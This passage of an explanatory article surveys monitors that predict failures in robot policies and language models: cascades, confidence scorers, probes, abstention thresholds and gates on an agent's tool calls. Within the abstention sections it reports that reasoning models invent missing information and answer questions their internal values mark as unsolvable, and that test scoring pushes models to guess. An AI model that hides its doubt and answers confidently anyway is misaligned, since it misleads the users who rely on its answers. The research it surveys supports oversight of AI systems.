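On real robots, Foresight had the highest ROC-AUC with three of four policies, at 87% to 93%. With the fourth, a simpler novelty score did slightly better, at 82% compared with Foresight's 79%.

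A monitor that doesn't read a policy's internal values can also be used on policies it wasn't trained on, but Foresight's results were uneven. After training on rollouts of a VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$, it reached a ROC-AUC of 94% on rollouts of a simpler policy, ACT. When it was trained on ACT and tested on $\pi_{0.5}$, it reached only 56%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ sometimes recovers from mistakes, for example by picking up a toy it missed earlier. A monitor that has seen only ACT's rollouts may treat such a recovery as a failure. The world model also needs a lot of computation, which could make Foresight too slow for fast movements.

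### Does acting on alarms help?

After an alarm, the robot can stop, retrace its movements or ask for help. Gu and colleagues let the rollouts in their tests continue without intervention, so the results show when SAFE would have stopped the robot but not what would have happened next. Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work.

Podolinsky and colleagues also used VLA-TuG's alarms to pause the VLA. In simulation, simple rules then chose a correction based on the predicted type of failure. If the robot was about to put an object in the wrong place, the system moved the gripper a short way toward the right one. If it predicted a bad grasp, it moved the gripper sideways. For most other types, the VLA made a new plan from the current position. In one example, a correction led the robot to put a mug on a shelf when it would otherwise have put it on the table. On the real robot, the gripper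 missed a toy mushroom without a correction but grasped it when the system moved the gripper toward it.

Podolinsky and colleagues write in their introduction that such corrections "can lead to enhanced success rates", but they support this only with selected examples. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate the corrections, so they report no measured gain in task success, in simulation or on the real robot.

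Choosing the right correction may be difficult. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG's first guess at the type of failure was right 20% to 26% of the time, averaged over the types. Always guessing the most common type would score 14%. The right type was among VLA-TuG's first three guesses 56% to 60% of the time. Stopping to ask a person would not require a diagnosis.

Any gain also depends on the rollouts that the alarms interrupt unnecessarily. Suppose 580 of 1,000 rollouts would fail, about the rate on LIBERO-X, and VLA-TuG performs as it did on unseen tasks with the 20% limit. It would warn in time of about 215 failures and interrupt about 65 of the 420 rollouts that would have succeeded. The robot would complete more tasks only if the corrections prevented more failures than they caused.

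## Language models: answering, abstaining or passing the question on

When a monitor rejects a language model's answer, another model can still answer the question before the user sees anything, whereas stopping a robot arm leaves its task unfinished. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over only if the first answer looks unreliable. The system can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know".

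### FrugalGPT's scorer

In March 2023, reading one million tokens (words or parts of words) cost $30 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and $0.20 with the small open model GPT-J. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade to exploit such price differences. Their monitor is DistilBERT, a language network much smaller than any of the models it judges. It reads the question and a model's answer and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1.

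To train the scorer, engineers run the candidate models on questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. DistilBERT learns to predict that mark from the text alone. Because it doesn't use the candidate models' internal values, it can score models that companies sell only as an online service.

One task was to read a news headline about gold and decide whether it reported the price as going up, going down, staying neutral or none of these. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the cascade sent each headline to GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to J1-Large, a model from AI21, and accepted that answer if the score was above 0.37. It sent the remaining headlines to GPT-4 and accepted every answer. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline, and its accuracy was 1.5% higher.

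Accuracy can rise because the most expensive model is sometimes wrong when a cheaper one is right. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right. The scorer accepted some of GPT-J's correct answers, so the system did not replace them with GPT-4's.

### Thresholds under a budget

The thresholds determine how many questions reach each model, and therefore the cost. If the three models cost $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ per question, and shares $d_2$ and $d_3$ of the questions reach the second and third, the average cost is

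$$c_1 + d_2\,c_2 + d_3\,c_3$$

If three models cost 1, 5 and 100 per question, and 40% of questions reach the second and 10% the third, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 per question, compared with 100 for always using the third. A cascade can also cost more than using its last model alone. When the first of two models costs 30 and the second 50, the cascade saves money only if the gate accepts more than 60% of the first model's answers.

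Chen and colleagues searched for the list of models and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the training questions within the budget. Twelve models allow 1,320 ordered lists of three, each with many possible thresholds. To shorten the search, they skipped lists whose models rarely disagreed, since asking another model would seldom change the answer. They also tested only some thresholds and interpolated between them.

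This method does not require calibrated scores. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.37 would accept some answers with a 60% chance of being wrong. That threshold could still be the best choice if GPT-4 did little better on those headlines, or if the budget did not cover more calls to it.

Chen and colleagues then measured how cheaply a cascade could match the best single model on each task:

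| Task | Best single model | Its cost | Cascade's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-price headlines | GPT-4 | $33.10 | $0.60 | 98.3% |
| Whether a legal sentence overrules an earlier case | GPT-4 | $9.70 | $2.60 | 73.3% |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.50 | $29.60 | 59.2% |

The first task has four possible answers and the second has two, so both resemble image classification more than open conversation. The saving was smallest on the task with free-text answers. The scorer also needs labelled questions similar to those it will score in use, and a company has to collect new ones when its customers start asking about something else.

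### When the cheap model's own confidence is enough

A cascade may not need a trained scorer if the first model's own confidence is already useful. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best rule for passing a question to a second model is the same as the rule for deferring to a clinician, except that the second model replaces the clinician and the cost of running it replaces the clinician's time.

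A threshold on the cheap model's confidence ignores how likely the expensive model is to be right. Suppose the cheap model has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly and the expensive model has a 52% chance, while on a second question the chances are 70% and 98%. The threshold sends the first question to the expensive model because the cheap model is less confident there, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. Sending the second question instead would raise it by 28 points.

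The first model's confidence is enough to decide whether to pass a question on when it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being right, as when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence may fail when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are random, or when the data in use differ from the training data.

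For the specialist test, the second network was trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but only 4% or 2% of the other photographs. The confidence threshold sent it non-dog photographs on which the first network had low confidence, and it classified these poorly. A small network was then trained to predict, from the first network's probabilities, where the second would do better. This learned rule passed on mostly dogs and was more accurate than the threshold. It gained little when the second network was trained on all the photographs.

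The learned rule can also fail to generalize. When trained on 8% of the other photographs, it did well on those but not on new ones, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. All of these experiments used images, and the first model's confidence was its largest class probability, but a language model has no such number for a whole answer.

### Token probabilities and truth

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each a probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these:

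$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i\mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The product is the probability the model gives to this exact wording. If a model gives "Canberra" 40%, "It's Canberra" 35% and "The capital is Canberra" 20%, it gives the right city 95% in total, but no single wording gets more than 40%.

Long answers also get low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%. Engineers can correct for length by using the geometric mean, which here is 95%, but this can hide the one token that matters. An answer with nineteen tokens at 99% and a doubtful date at 30% has a geometric mean of 93%, so it ranks above an answer with all twenty tokens at 92%.

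A system can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning, as the radiology filter based on semantic entropy does. This fails when a model repeats its mistakes. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested two models from a widely used commercial family on tool calls, which are instructions to other software. When they asked again, 94% to 96% of the calls were identical. Agreement therefore predicted correctness with a ROC-AUC of only 57% to 62%. On models whose answers varied more, the ROC-AUC reached 76% to 81%.

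### Scorers, probes and self-knowledge

Three kinds of monitor try to estimate correctness more directly:

| Monitor | What it reads | Available before the answer | Needs internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorer | Question and finished answer | No | No |
| Probe | Internal values of the answering model | Yes | Yes |
| Trained self-knowledge estimate | Question, through the answering model itself | Yes | Yes |

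A monitor that runs before the cheap model answers can avoid running that model at all. A scorer can run only after the model has answered, but it can catch a mistake in the answer to an easy question.

Zhao and colleagues at Amazon used an open language model as the scorer, with no extra training. The scorer is given the request and the proposed action and asked whether the action is correct, and the monitor uses the probability it assigns to "yes". On 139 solutions to difficult programming problems, a large scorer reached a ROC-AUC of 82.5%, compared with 59.8% for the confidence stated by the model that wrote the code. Across five other sets of tasks, a smaller scorer beat stated confidence by only 2.2 points.

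Much of the benefit came from reading the scorer's confidence as a probability instead of having it write a number. When the same scorer wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its ROC-AUC was 9 to 18 points lower on five of six datasets.

A probe is usually a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the answering model's internal values. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a program will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. Its ROC-AUC was 88.1%, compared with 65.7% for predictions based only on the length of the request, so the probe was not just detecting long requests.

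Probes can still succeed largely by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared probes with simpler signals. Early in a model's reasoning, its internal values added little to comparisons across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. For a cascade, recognizing hard questions may be enough, because those are the ones to pass on.

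*What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe in this way to decide when a small model should send a larger "teacher" model a question. The probe's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes, was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. A perfect probe would score 0, and one that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

The third monitor comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The estimate rose when they added a relevant document or a hint to the question. They also tested "P(True)", for which a model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that the answer is true. P(True) needs no training, only access to that probability.

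Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared P(True) and P(IK) with the models' own decisions to abstain. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and obtained P(IK) by asking the models instead of by training. For each score, Moon withheld as many answers as the model had withheld itself. Per 100 abstentions, the models' own decisions withheld about seven more correct answers than using P(True) did, but about six fewer than using P(IK). The result for P(IK) depended on which program graded the answers.

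### Unfamiliar subjects

A monitor trained on one subject may not work on another. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether answers would be correct on quite different sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Factual recall may be a favourable case for this kind of transfer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier research in which probes worked on similar tasks but failed on qualitatively different ones.

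A monitor can also still rank well on a new subject when its threshold no longer works. The Anthropic researchers found that P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them. Moon corrected P(True) using trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied it to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects. With a threshold of 75%, the gate scored worse than giving the model the option to write "I abstain".

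The scorer in *Proxy Confidence* did better on this kind of test. Zhao and colleagues fitted its calibration on other datasets and tested it on the difficult programming problems, where its ROC-AUC was 83.6%. None of these tests compares all three monitors on the same questions, so they don't show which is best.

### The break-even confidence

Whichever monitor supplies the probability, the system needs a threshold for answering. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose $k$ points. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average. This is more than zero when

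$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The last row is the earlier example of Chow's rule, in which the loss for an error was 20 times the loss for withholding. Adding one point to every outcome turns the losses of 0, 1 and 20 into scores of 1, 0 and −19 without changing the decision. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that any three rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduce to one break-even confidence.

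When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only help a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models keep producing plausible false statements, or hallucinations. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With no penalty, it scores 60 if it abstains when unsure and about 68 if it guesses. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would score about 60 + 8 − 96 = −28, while abstaining would still score 60.

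Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess. The proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the main tests and state the threshold $t$ in each question, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

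OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter summary, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. That is true, but a model that abstained on everything would be useless. To avoid errors and still answer most questions, a model needs a good estimate of when it is right.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test with a penalty of 1, meaning that the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and only three models scored above zero at first. The test now covers current models. On the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it was wrong on about 12% of questions and gave no full answer to about 9%.

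Those answers are well worth having if each error loses one point. If each lost nine, they would score 79 − 108 = −29, lower than the score for never answering, although the model might answer fewer questions if it were told the penalty. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it failed to get right, the lowest rate of any model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably abstains on most questions, had the third lowest rate, 8%.

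### Telling a model the threshold

Stating the threshold in the question is simpler than building a gate, but models don't reliably follow it. Moon gave the open models 1,000 short questions with the rule written out. At a threshold of 75%, every model scored worse than it would have by never answering.

Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, a far larger effect than changing the threshold had. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models also failed a simpler test in which the prompt gave the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold.

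Larger models respond to a stated threshold, but imprecisely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the OpenAI argument published in *Nature*, tests four leading models. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

Language models seem to use some internal estimate of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's abstentions depended much more on its calibrated confidence than on the difficulty of the question. The model abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. A customer-service system and a medical one need different thresholds, so a single fixed threshold would suit at most one of them.

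This is a good reason to keep the threshold outside the model. An external gate can never let through more answers at a 90% threshold than at 50%. In Moon's tests, a gate using P(True) did clearly better than the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% threshold when it was calibrated on the same questions. Its advantage at 75% was uncertain.

The number of abstentions does not show whether a model abstains on the right questions, so *I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for a best guess after each abstention. For example, if a model abstains on 40 questions and 35 of its guesses are wrong, most of the abstentions prevented errors, but if only 15 are wrong, the model withheld 25 correct answers.

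### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no right answer for a model to be confident about. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of questions with missing information, false assumptions, outdated facts or unknown answers. They made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

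In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion, although size usually improves accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average, and often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not help it abstain, and on one dataset it abstained less. The researchers suspect that rewarding only correct final answers during training teaches models to always answer, much as Kalai and colleagues argue about tests.

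The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models still answered problems that their internal values indicated were unsolvable. A monitor that reads those values might therefore catch cases that the answer does not show. Instructions that described when to abstain also helped, without causing many unnecessary abstentions. The grading was imperfect, since the model that judged whether an answer counted as an abstention matched human judgments 88% of the time.

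### Gating an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database or a payment system. It acts on its own output, so its mistakes can do harm directly, whereas a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can be overconfident that it needs a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse. The two decisions also have different consequences, so they need separate confidence thresholds.

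*ToolGate* (2026) describes a gate that decides whether to run each tool call an agent proposes. If the gate blocks a call, the agent receives a short message that the system skipped it. The gate decides before the call runs because an agent that reads a misleading result can come to believe it.

Zhao and colleagues tested such a gate. They asked their scorer for a yes or no, and also measured the log-probability it assigned to each value in the call, such as the amount of a refund. To discount values that are common in any request, they subtracted the log-probability the scorer assigned to the same value without the request. The yes-or-no score was better at judging whole calls, and the likelihood scores were better at finding wrong values. When a required value was missing from the request, the yes-or-no score had a ROC-AUC of 51.7%, close to chance, while a combination of scores reached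 69.7%.

A high likelihood score usually suggests that an answer is reliable, but on some tasks it indicates an error. A gate that treats it as a sign of reliability on those tasks does worse than chance. Engineers therefore have to check on labelled examples, for each kind of task, whether high scores go with correct answers or with errors.

In the gating test, the system accepted the highest-scoring half of the calls, and the rest would go to a person. The accuracy of accepted calls was 5 percentage points higher than without the gate on one set of tasks and 16 points higher on another. If 700 of 1,000 calls were correct and the gain were 16 points, the gate would accept 500 calls, 430 of them correct, so 70 errors would get through instead of 300. A person would have to check the other 500 calls, of which 270 would be correct.

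The scores help a person choose which call to check when they can check only one per task. The researchers inserted one error into each task and allowed one check. Choosing the call by its score found the error 92% of the time on one set of tasks and 65% on the other, compared with 42% and 40% for choosing at random.

They measured completed tasks with a different arrangement. The agent's call ran, and the agent then received the score along with the result and decided what to do next. To test whether the score itself mattered, they also gave agents a random number in its place:

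| What the agent received with each result | Command-line tasks completed | App tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| A notice that a check had taken place, without a score | 38.9% | – |
| A random number | 44.0% | about 73% |
| The confidence score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On the 193 command-line tasks, the agent with the score completed 29 that it would otherwise have failed and failed 6 that it would otherwise have completed. The score also worked clearly better than a random number. On the 417 app tasks, a random number worked just as well, so the gain there is not evidence that the agent used the information in the score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error. A failed step in the app tasks usually produced an error message, while half of the wrong command-line steps produced none.

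The method applies only to actions that a reader could judge from the request and the call. If a customer gives the wrong account number, the call matches the request, so the scorer cannot detect the mistake.

Scoring a call took about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter scorer. The researchers suggest running the scorer while the tool is working, which hides the delay, and letting the call proceed if the scorer takes too long. That is reasonable for looking up a record. For a refund or a deletion, the gate has to hold the call until the score arrives, and should block it if no score comes.
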